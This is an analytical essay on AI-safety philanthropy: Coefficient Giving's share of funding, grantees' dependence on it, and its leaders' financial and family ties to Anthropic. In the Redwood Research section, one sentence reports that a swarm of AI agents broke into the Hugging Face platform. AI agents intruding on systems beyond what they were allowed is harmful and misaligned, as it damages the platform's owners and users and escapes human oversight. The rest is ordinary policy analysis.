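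Her initial analysis covered 509 published trials, according to ScienceBlog. A drug looked 49 percent more effective, relative to the other treatments in its trial, when its manufacturer was a sponsor. The drugs were the same, so the choice of drug can't explain this. Oostrom also confirmed the suspicion about the older comparisons, that companies test more effective drugs and pick weaker ones to compare them with.

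Oostrom found that trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and most of the gap disappeared when she added unpublished trials to the data. She found no evidence that companies had designed their trials differently in any way she could measure. The gap also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

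If something similar happened in AI governance, reading what funded groups have published wouldn't reveal it. Every published report could be honest even if one in favour of a pause had been left unpublished. Think tanks don't register their research questions in advance, so nobody outside could count the missing reports. The comparison is limited, though, because a drug company often runs the trial and controls the data, whereas a think tank usually owns its drafts, so its director would have to suppress them.

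Having more than one funder may reduce each funder's influence. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 percent of those with both industry and other funding. But this is again a simple comparison, and companies may be more willing to fund a trial alone when they are confident of a favourable result.

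Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached a conclusion that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without. That difference could be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two proportions, 0.99 to 1.60, includes 1.

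### Foundation money and the civil rights movement

Open Philanthropy's grants are probably more like those American foundations made to Black civil rights organisations, when donors also had to choose between moderates and militants.

Jenkins and Eckert (1986) combined newspaper data on the movement's activities with data on its funding to find out whether outside money had started the movement, and whether donors had then tamed it. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides that summarises their work, protest came before the money, so donors hadn't created the movement. Once donors arrived, they favoured the more moderate organisations, especially as protest continued past the mid-1960s. Their giving declined after 1973, when disruption had already died down.

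Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money "channeled" organisations in a more moderate direction, but they also found exceptions. Some donors knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them, and the funding doesn't seem to have distracted the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda.

If moderate organisations get the grants and expand, the movement's paid staff will become more moderate on average even if no organisation changes its position. This uneven growth looks a lot like funders changing groups' positions. The timing of the grants shows that money didn't cause the first protests, but records of protests and grants alone can't show whether funders chose groups that were already moderate or made groups more moderate.

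Even if an organisation softened after a grant, the donor's opinions might not be the reason. Suzanne Staggenborg studied American pro-choice organisations over time and, according to *Organizational Issues*, found that those with professional staff shifted towards more conventional tactics and survived hard times better. Having paid staff may make a group less interested in street protest, whoever funds it.

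Haines (1984) asked how radical groups affect the income of moderate ones. Radicals might provoke a backlash that hurts everyone, or they might frighten donors into supporting moderates. He found that funding for Black organisations rose between 1950 and 1970, both for the movement as a whole and for its moderates, and he interpreted this as a result of militancy. Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that Haines tested the idea in a later book using "exogenous income", his term for support from outside sources, including churches, labour unions, foundations and corporations.

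Haines measured income, so his figures can't show whether any organisation changed its position. Court victories, new laws and television coverage could also explain why donors gave more in those years. If he was right, pause campaigners may be bringing governance groups some of their money, because a donor who finds a shutdown alarming may give more to people who want reporting rules.

The closest historical parallel to Open Philanthropy may be the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, which was the NAACP's biggest funder in the early twentieth century. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls the fund's influence on the NAACP's agenda "movement capture". According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Exploring the Problem of Black Movement Capture by White-Dominated Philanthropy*, she argues that the fund helped to turn the organisation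 away from fighting mob violence and towards equality in education.

Francis identifies the NAACP's priority before the change and describes the bargaining over the grant, neither of which a researcher could learn from grant totals alone. A donor who had merely picked a like-minded group would have had little to bargain about, so the case suggests that the funder influenced the NAACP. But it is one case, and it doesn't show what the NAACP would have done without the money.

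### What changes when the donor has nothing to sell?

A company in *Hall of Mirrors* makes money if a regulator softens a rule. Moskovitz says that a foundation holds his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. If so, he has no financial motive to buy favourable reports about AI policy, and the "comments for sale" reading is much less plausible.

Even among companies, the wish to buy political influence may motivate only a small share of charitable giving. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that share at 6.3 percent in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*. A company also gains most when the regulator doesn't know about the gift. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of its grants, which makes it easier for an official to discount a grantee's advice if she wants to.

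A donor who gives up the personal benefit from his shares can still have a financial interest in their value. Suppose a school's scholarship fund owns shares in a brewery. The woman who runs the fund earns nothing from beer, but if the town votes to close its pubs, she will have fewer scholarships to hand out, so she may be unusually receptive to arguments for keeping the pubs open. A donor who wants to give away as much as possible could feel the same about a pause that would lower the value of Anthropic. This motive is weaker than personal profit, because he could also decide that a pause does more good than anything the shares would pay for.

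Selection doesn't depend on a profit motive, and it may be stronger when the donor has a theory of how AI could go wrong. Such a donor will have opinions about nearly everything an AI policy group publishes, whereas a soft drinks company that funds a children's charity cares about a few rules on sugar and has no opinion on most of the charity's work.

Uneven growth doesn't require a profit motive either. It depends on the donor's share of the field's funding. A donor that pays most of the salaries can determine what most of the paid staff work on, whereas its preferences would make little difference if many other donors were funding different kinds of work.

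How much reason a group has to censor itself depends on the subject. Peabody had an obvious reason to dislike criticism of coal. A group that believes Moskovitz about his shares has less reason to think that criticising Anthropic would anger him, though it may still worry about the advisers who recommend the grants. It has more reason to be careful about advocating a pause, because a donor might sincerely believe that pause campaigns make a disaster more likely. A director who needs her grant renewed has as much to fear from a sincere objection as from a selfish one. She may have more, because a company will often lose interest once a rule is final, while a donor can hold a conviction for decades.

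A shared outlook probably forms more easily in AI governance than it did between Coca-Cola's managers and the children's dentists, who presumably didn't live together or plan to work for each other. Many people in AI governance and at its main funder come from the same movement, and some of them have friends or spouses at Anthropic. These social ties can shape their beliefs regardless of where Moskovitz keeps his shares.

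So the studies of corporate donors give little support to Elmore's claim that Open Philanthropy refused her because it serves Anthropic's interests, since that claim depends on Open Philanthropy having a motive like a company's. The milder charge that one donor's money has made the field more moderate than it would otherwise be is much easier to defend, because it could be true even if everyone at Open Philanthropy judged the pause entirely on its merits. But it concerns the field as a whole, and doesn't show that any particular group has changed or hidden its views.

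## How much do AI governance groups depend on one funder?

The charge of self-censorship is more plausible for groups that get a larger share of their income from Good Ventures or from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. A think tank that gets nine tenths of its income from one donor might have to close if it annoyed him, whereas one that gets a tenth could survive losing his support.

Open Philanthropy is clearly the largest funder. By 2023 it had directed $330 million to work on extreme risks from AI, and Campos and Schiff call it the main grantmaker in the field. But the figures for individual groups are harder to establish than one would expect for charities with public accounts.

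### Working out one group's share

A group's dependence on one funder is the amount the funder gave divided by the group's income. The grant figure comes from Coefficient Giving's grants database or Good Ventures' tax return. For American groups, the income figure comes from Form 990, a public return that charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from IRS filings, lists $13.0 million in grants from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024 to the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that later published the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Good Ventures gave $9.19 million of this, or 71 percent, in two grants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million, and nobody else gave more than $400,000.

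But the answer depends on the year. Both of Good Ventures' grants are listed under 2023, so on these figures it supplied at least three quarters of the Center's traceable grants that year and none the next. Cause IQ, another database of charity filings, puts the Center's 2022 revenue at $6.66 million and lists a $5.16 million grant from Good Ventures, probably one of the same two. The same grant can appear under different years because a charity generally counts it as income when the donor promises it, while a foundation lists it when it pays. If the Center counted the $5.16 million in 2022, Good Ventures provided 77 percent of its revenue that year, and its share for 2023 and 2024 combined falls from 71 percent to 51 percent.

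The $13.0 million also includes only grants from institutions that report to the IRS. If a wealthy individual or a foreign foundation gave the Center money, the true share is lower.

Other gaps could make the true share higher. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds, and its filings list the foundation as the giver without showing whose account the money came from. The account holder may or may not be someone Coefficient Giving advises. The Center also received $361,000 from Georgetown University, which houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that received $55 million from Open Philanthropy. If the Georgetown grant came through CSET, some of it may originally have been Open Philanthropy's money.

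### Seven more groups

The safety lab FAR AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had won commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. It named five principal supporters and said its "diverse funding base" would help it stay independent. But one grant seems to make up nearly all the money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy, copied from the funder's database. Even if the commitments totaled $35 million, a figure FAR AI would presumably have announced, this grant would be 82 percent of them. Open Philanthropy had also given FAR AI money that April, which would raise the funder's share further.

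A single year's revenue can hide a group's dependence on a large donor. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of $22,100 in 2024 and spent $2.92 million. It covered the difference from savings, much of which probably came from Open Philanthropy, which had recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021 and then another $10.7 million over 18 months.

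Smith reported that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. This is about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. The grant makes Redwood very dependent on one funder, but it may also make Redwood bolder for a while, since a group with years of funding has less reason to worry about renewal. Redwood's independence matters outside the field too, because OpenAI brought it in to analyse how a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

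Grants to several governance groups are public, but the grant figures alone don't show what share of each group's income they provide. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, starting with $450,000 in 2020 and including three in 2024 that totaled $3.5 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received a two-year, $11.5 million grant in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Grants of this size can pay for many salaries, so they fit the pattern of uneven growth whatever their exact share of income.

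Dependence on one funder is hard to measure at RAND and CSET, because each does its AI work inside a much larger institution. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) records a $10 million gift over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The gift is a small part of RAND's revenue, which is hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it from the US government. But it could be most of Canary's budget, and the Canary team would be the ones worried about losing it. The Form 990s that RAND and Georgetown file don't report Canary's or CSET's finances separately.

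The Horizon Institute pays fellows to work on technology policy in government offices and think tanks. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, named Horizon's fellows as an example of work that Good Ventures funds. A think tank that hosts a fellow gets an extra researcher whose salary doesn't appear in its income, so even accurate accounts would understate how much it relies on this funder.

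| Group | Money from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Share of the group's income |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $9.2 million in two grants | 51 to 71 percent of traceable grants in 2023 and 2024 |
| FAR AI | $28.7 million over three years | Probably more than 80 percent of commitments made in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | At least $20.1 million in early grants, then $36 million | Meaningless for 2024, when it lived on savings |
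| GovAI | $13.0 million in ten grants | Grants alone don't show it |
| IAPS | $11.5 million over two years | Grants alone don't show it |
| RAND | $10 million over three years for one project | Tiny for RAND, possibly large for the project |
| CSET | $55 million | Hidden in Georgetown's accounts |
| Horizon Institute | Funded by Good Ventures | Grants alone don't show it |

The clearest evidence of heavy dependence on one funder comes from FAR AI, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. These groups are peripheral to the dispute over AI governance, since the first two do mostly technical research and the third does a good deal of it. How much policy institutes such as GovAI and IAPS depend on one funder is still unclear.

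### Does Good Ventures supply 95 percent?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the forum LessWrong, and has complained that Lightcone can no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. In late 2024 he argued with Muehlhauser about how much Open Philanthropy's donors other than Good Ventures mattered. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures was, and would probably remain, "95%+ of the giving that OP is influencing". Muehlhauser replied that this wasn't true, "including specifically for my team", but gave no figure. As a counterexample, he cited a fund pooled from several donors.

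Habryka then worked out how much difference that fund made:

1. He guessed that Good Ventures had supplied about 20 percent of the pool, which left about $20 million a year from other donors for four years.
2. Other people had helped to set up the fund, so he gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for the outside money, or $10 million a year.
3. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Adding $10 million makes $610 million, of which the outside money is 1.6 percent.
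4. Three such funds would bring in $30 million, just under 5 percent of the new total. Habryka hadn't seen that many and didn't think they existed.

He added that even with full credit for the fund, he doubted the outside share would pass 5 percent. His arithmetic is right, but he extrapolated from one fund, and Open Philanthropy was moving more outside money than that. Coefficient Giving later put other donors' contributions in 2024 at over $100 million.

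How far this lowers Good Ventures' share depends on the credit Open Philanthropy deserves for the other donors' gifts:

$$s = \frac{G}{G + cN}$$

Here $G$ is what Good Ventures gives on the adviser's recommendation, $N$ is what other donors give, and $c$ is the fraction of $N$ they wouldn't have given without the adviser. Outside gifts count in full when $c$ is 1 but drop out when $c$ is 0, so that Good Ventures then accounts for the whole total by definition.

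For 2025, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in total, with over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Using round numbers for both years, and Habryka's $600 million for Good Ventures in 2024, the formula gives these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' share with full credit for other gifts | 86% | 80% |
| Good Ventures' share with half credit | 92% | 89% |
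| Credit needed for the share to be 95% | 32% | 21% |

So Habryka could still defend 95 percent for 2024 only if two thirds of the outside money would have gone to the same places without Open Philanthropy. For 2025, that share would have to be almost four fifths. He also discounts only the outside money. Moskovitz and Tuna would presumably have given away much of their fortune with different advisers, some of it to the same charities, so to be consistent he would have to discount Good Ventures' gifts too.

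A director worried about her budget cares about who can stop the money, not who deserves credit for it. A grant from another donor makes her safer if she fears Moskovitz, but it helps much less if she fears the staff who recommend the grants and the other donor takes advice from the same staff. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more donors are joining all the time. Their arrival reduces the field's dependence on Tuna and Moskovitz but may increase its dependence on Coefficient Giving.

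The 95 percent figure also covers every cause, including malaria and farm animals, so it can't be used for AI governance alone. Habryka and Muehlhauser hardly disagreed about governance groups, since Habryka conceded that he knew less about this area and could imagine the share there being "substantially lower."

Part of the reason may be that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and Open Philanthropy was recommending such work to other donors. Muehlhauser said millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for it, and that good projects were scarcer than money. Habryka objected that these donors turned down many more recommendations than Good Ventures did, so a group that relied on them was less likely to get funding. He was unsure what share they funded, and wouldn't have been very surprised if it was 60 percent.

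Habryka's guesses about individual groups were less reliable than his arithmetic. He thought FAR AI depended less on Open Philanthropy than other groups did, and he guessed, while stressing his uncertainty, that Redwood could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Both groups received very large grants in 2025.

### How one group's independence can cost another

Some groups deliberately avoid Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka gave the examples of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical safety research, and METR, which tests what AI models can do. Both wanted to limit conflicts of interest, in ARC's case because of a personal tie between its founder and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. Habryka thought this had the unfortunate side effect of making everyone else rely more on Open Philanthropy, because ARC and METR took up a very large part of what other donors had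 to give.

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, with $80 million from one big funder and $20 million from everyone else. If every group receives the same mix, each depends on the big funder for 80 percent of its money. If two groups with combined budgets of $10 million then decide to take money only from other funders, the remaining groups have $90 million to spend, $80 million of it from the big funder. Their dependence rises to 89 percent, even though the field still gets the same total from the big funder and from everyone else.

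If the groups with the best reputations refuse the main funder's money, they use up other donations that would have let less famous groups refuse it too. This could affect policy as well as budgets.

The example depends on the assumption that ARC and METR's donors would otherwise have supported other groups in the field. Some probably would have, but a donor who gave to METR because it avoids conflicts of interest might have kept the money or spent it on something unrelated to AI. Habryka didn't say how much of the independent money the two groups took. ARC also wasn't fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which had supported it in 2022, and Muehlhauser said he would be willing to support it again.

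The effect should also weaken as more donors start giving. Two groups can absorb most of a small pool of independent funding, but they would struggle to absorb several hundred million dollars a year.

### Who else gives?

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants in the field, compares what the main funders gave in 2025 with what they are likely to give in 2026. It covers AI safety broadly, so technical research makes up much of the total, and many of the figures are best guesses:

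| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, governance and training |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Projects it recommends to major donors, plus its own funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly work on reducing existential risk from AI, with Jaan Tallinn's money |
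| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Fast grants that independent regrantors choose in public |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
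| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Four funding rounds a year, using a version of Tallinn's process |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | New projects and individuals |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the money in 2025 and would supply 56 percent in 2026. Its share would fall even though its giving would more than double, because other funders' giving would grow faster.

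The forecast is uncertain. Berger warned in March that Coefficient Giving might not increase its AI giving dramatically in 2026, because it wanted to work on building new organisations that could use more money later. If its AI giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, its share would drop to about a third. But by early September, according to Smith, Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, roughly double its 2025 total, which makes the higher estimate for AI more believable. Longview's $350 million figure is based only on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first.

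The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is probably too low. The bulletin counts 226 AI grants on Coefficient Giving's public list, but the funder says its technical safety team alone gave $157 million across more than 200 grants. Either the other AI teams made very few grants or the public list leaves some out.

Some money appears twice in the table. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, for instance. The first backers of Habryka's new fund, Lightcone Commons, include Moskovitz and Tallinn. So a group that gets a grant from one of the funder's best-known critics may still be spending some of Moskovitz's money.

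Tallinn's fund is much smaller than Coefficient Giving, but his priorities are much closer to those of the pause campaigners. His priorities include speed limits for AI development, off-switches, liability laws and committees that could veto dangerous projects. The bulletin's table omits the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. Groups that want strict limits on AI therefore have donors to approach, though these donors have far less to give than Coefficient Giving.

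New groups and individuals can also try smaller sources. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has raised about $30 million over three years, tries to fill urgent gaps. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces another fund for early-stage projects and argues that this niche needs many more funders. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. It said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected to keep increasing its governance grants, but that its staff would spend more time looking for gaps themselves. Groups that staff haven't noticed therefore have one fewer way to apply for funding, even though there is more money in the field.

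The shares also depend on which groups count as AI governance. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, plans to spend $500 million. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* lists the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute among the first recipients. They work on matters such as accountability and civil rights. Counting groups like these would make AI governance look much less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But pause campaigners mostly complain about groups that worry about catastrophe, and those groups can't pay their staff with grants meant for civil rights work.

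A group that finds another donor may still depend on money tied to the AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, like Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, so a group that replaced all its Good Ventures money with grants from Tallinn and Schmidt would still depend on early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and staff are also expected to donate.

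## What ties the funder to Anthropic?

The two closest ties between Coefficient Giving and Anthropic are undisputed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the grants, bought shares in Anthropic's first funding round.

How much these ties could have affected grants depends on who had power over them, and when. Karnofsky's household has a very large personal stake in Anthropic, but he now works there and no longer sits on either board that runs the funder. Moskovitz sits on both boards, but says he gets no personal benefit from his Anthropic shares.

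### Karnofsky's career

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, then ran Open Philanthropy as chief executive and later as co-chief executive, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In the latter role he oversaw the grants on AI safety, while Alexander Berger oversaw global health. When Karnofsky left in 2024, Moskovitz thanked Amodei for "luring him to San Francisco" to meet Moskovitz and his wife about fourteen years earlier, long before Anthropic existed.

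| Period | Karnofsky's main work | Power over AI grants | Interest in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Leading Open Philanthropy | Yes | None, since the company didn't exist |
| 2021 to about 2023 | Leading or co-leading Open Philanthropy | Yes | His wife is a founder with shares |
| About 2023 to 2024 | AI safety standards, at Open Philanthropy | Little, by his account, apart from a board seat | The same |
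| 2024 | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | None, apart from the board seat | The same |
| From January 2025 | Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | None known since he left the board | The same, plus his own job |

The conflict of interest was greatest from 2021 to about 2023, when Karnofsky was in charge of AI grants and his wife was helping run an AI company. He cited the conflict as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy, writing that he had mostly stopped working on grants and that the organization would benefit from less confusion about his role, especially given his marriage.

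He also wrote that he had been doing his new kind of work for over a year, so he had probably moved away from everyday grantmaking by the time Open Philanthropy turned down Holly Elmore's pause proposal in 2023. This makes it less likely that he personally refused her, but he could still have influenced the decision, because he was still on the board and the people who refused her had worked under him.

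Anthropic didn't announce that it had hired Holden Karnofsky. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported the hire after he updated his LinkedIn profile. The company confirmed that he had joined in January and was working under Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

Karnofsky said in 2024 that he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being", but he has since left. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the boards of the two bodies that employ most of its staff. Cari Tuna chairs both boards, and Moskovitz and Berger are members of both. Elie Hassenfeld is on the board of the company whose staff recommend grants, and Rakesh Mehta is on the research organisation's board.

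Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, an earlier version of the same page, also lists Karnofsky on neither board, so he must have left before the name changed in November 2025. Neither version gives the date he left, and it remains unclear whether he was still a director of the funder when he started work at Anthropic.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

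Mathews and Goldman's article supports Remmelt Ellen's claim that Karnofsky shared a home with the Amodeis. They report that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while engaged to each other. A commenter on one of Karnofsky's posts later pointed out that OpenAI had made both siblings vice-presidents after he joined its board. Nobody in that discussion offered evidence that he had arranged the promotions, but he was helping to oversee an organisation that employed his partner and her brother.

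Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI was a formal exchange in which its staff recommended funding and its leader got a board seat, with a vote on how OpenAI was run. Its connection to Anthropic is more personal, and may be a connection to the Amodeis, who already had ties to Open Philanthropy in 2017. If so, a rule about grants to Anthropic would not cover most of that connection.

### What does Karnofsky's household own?

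Karnofsky has disclosed his interest many times. He has said that his wife owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he often opens meetings by mentioning the conflict. But he left the shares out of one post, assuming readers would expect his wife to own a lot of Anthropic, and added the disclosure after someone asked. He declined to say how many shares she had.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, later supplied the number. Amodei held about 241.4 million shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Their value follows from the founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their equity:

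1. At the price of the November 2026 offering, the seven founders' combined promise came to $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.
2. If that is 80 percent, their total holding was worth $140 billion.
3. The founders own nearly equal amounts, so Amodei's share was worth about $20 billion.
4. She would give away $16 billion of this and keep $4 billion.

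Karnofsky had described her 80 percent pledge years earlier and said it wasn't legally binding. Even if she keeps it, a pause that halved Anthropic's share price would cost the household about $2 billion and the charities she supports about $8 billion.

He said at the same time that she had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. A law that hurt OpenAI would therefore cost his household money too, which complicates the simplest version of the charge, that he has a reason to favour Anthropic over its rivals. But the size of her holding isn't public, and a general pause would hurt both companies.

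Amodei also receives new shares and options as part of her pay, which made up about $13.3 million of her $16.4 million compensation in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. This is tiny next to $20 billion, but she would still have a conflict of interest even if she gave away everything she owned today.

### How much of Anthropic does Moskovitz own?

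Forbes had estimated by November 2025 that the Anthropic stake Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit vehicle was worth $500 million, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes dated the move to early 2025, didn't name the vehicle, and later wrote that the stake amounted to at most 0.8 percent of the company.

Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, counting the new money. Multiplying gives the most that Moskovitz's stake could have been worth at that price:

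$$0.008 \times \$965\text{ billion} \approx \$7.7\text{ billion}$$

The true figure may be much lower, because Forbes gave 0.8 percent as an upper limit on the couple's stake. If Forbes calculated that limit before the May funding round, the new shares sold in the round would have reduced the percentage. A 0.8 percent stake before the round would have been worth $7.2 billion, because investors valued the company at $900 billion before the new investment.

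The two Forbes figures are consistent if the shares were worth $500 million when they were transferred. Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion in January 2025, and $500 million is 0.83 percent of that. But if the shares were worth $500 million in November, when Anthropic was worth well over $60 billion, the couple's percentage was correspondingly smaller.

The ceiling also moves with the share price. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November 2026 offering, 0.8 percent would be worth $12 billion. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the couple's total donations at more than $4 billion. If they own close to 0.8 percent, a pause that halved Anthropic's value would leave them about $6 billion less to donate.

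Moskovitz replied to the criticism, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." If so, this loss would reduce the foundation's giving rather than the couple's own wealth.

Outsiders can't yet confirm where the shares are. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private investments under general headings and, as Protos found, doesn't name Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is public, a later filing should list the shares if Good Ventures holds them directly.

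Berger replied that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which is a fair correction to anyone who says the adviser owns part of Anthropic. But before the renaming, Open Philanthropy wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz covered its operating costs. So the staff who choose which AI groups to recommend have been paid with money from a couple whose foundation, by Moskovitz's account, owns Anthropic shares.

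The couple's seats on the boards matter for the same reason. The donors' interests could be separated from the staff's judgement if Moskovitz and Tuna only paid for grants, but they also help govern the organisation that employs the staff. This doesn't show that they have ever mentioned Anthropic's share price to a grantmaker, and a sensible donor would avoid doing so, but a grantmaker wouldn't need to be told about the couple's holdings.

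Protos reported all this while covering a viral post by Kevin Bass, who used the shares to make a much wider accusation. Protos said it hadn't checked whether his account was true. Some of the funder's grantees have also written about the ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described Karnofsky's marriage and his role in founding the funder, and disclosed in the same sentence that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main source of money.

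### What does the conflict-of-interest policy cover?

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a public summary of its internal policy that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. One example it gave of a conflict of interest was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

Grant investigators had extra duties:

1. Each investigator kept a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covered family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supported them financially, former employers, and mentors or people they had mentored. They had to update it at least once a year.
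2. The legal team reviewed the list, consulted leadership and decided which conflicts needed action.
3. For a mild conflict, the investigator might only have to tell the people approving the grant. For a more serious one, an independent reviewer might assess the grant, or the investigator might have to step aside.
4. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator had to make sure that their manager and the other approvers knew about the conflict.

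The legal team also considered whether anyone else could reasonably do the review, so someone with a serious conflict might stay involved in a small field where few colleagues knew the subject.

Other rules applied to all staff, who had to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they couldn't politely refuse, and get approval before taking outside pay. They couldn't trade on confidential information or trade shares in companies on a restricted list, which the summary doesn't name. As the summary words it, the restricted list limited trading rather than ownership, so an employee who already owned shares in a listed company could apparently keep them.

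These rules are reasonable for stopping someone from steering a grant to a friend. The accusation about Anthropic is different, because Anthropic isn't asking for a grant. For example, an investigator married to an Anthropic engineer might look into a group that wants to shut the company down, and her household could lose money if the group succeeds. The policy told investigators to list "any other interests" that might create a conflict, so it probably covered her, as long as she or the lawyers saw the connection.

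If she never looks into the pause group, she has no investigation to step aside from and no approvers to inform. A general clause asked staff to report any other conflict to the legal team, but she would first have to notice that not looking into a group was a decision. Because the funder finds most of its grantees itself, a pause group could easily miss out this way.

The policy also did little to address conflicts of interest among the organization's leaders. From 2021 to about 2023, Karnofsky was one of the leaders the lawyers were supposed to consult. He could recuse himself from a particular grant, but everyone on staff working on AI would still know that their boss's wife was president of Anthropic. An employee with no conflict of her own to disclose might have avoided funding Anthropic's harshest critics. No rule in the policy would have prevented this, though the policy gives no evidence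 that it happened.

The summary also leaves out Moskovitz and Tuna, because it applies to "team members" and doesn't mention donors or directors. This was easy to defend when Good Ventures was almost the only client, since people may give away their own money for whatever reasons they like. It is harder now that Coefficient Giving advises many donors, because someone who asks it where to give for AI safety has an interest in knowing that a board member's foundation holds Anthropic shares.

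Outsiders also can't see how well the rules worked, because investigators disclosed their conflicts to colleagues rather than to the public. A forum commenter reminded Karnofsky that in 2017, under his leadership, Open Philanthropy had decided to generally stop publishing "relationship disclosures", which would have shown who was close to whom for each grant. The full internal policy may well be stricter than the summary, but the public would need to know who stepped aside from which decisions to judge whether it protected grants from the Anthropic ties.

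### Karnofsky's answer to his critics

When Karnofsky announced that he was going to Carnegie to write about AI risk, most of the replies were friendly. One commenter agreed that leaving the funder made sense, but thought the conflict of interest became more alarming if he was going to influence national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from an AI pause, and that he could perhaps reduce the problem by selling shares.

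Karnofsky answered that his wife didn't plan to sell all her shares. He said the decision was hers, and that selling or donating them all could affect how Anthropic was run because they carried important voting rights. He added that selling them wouldn't make him look much more impartial, because he would still be married to the company's president.

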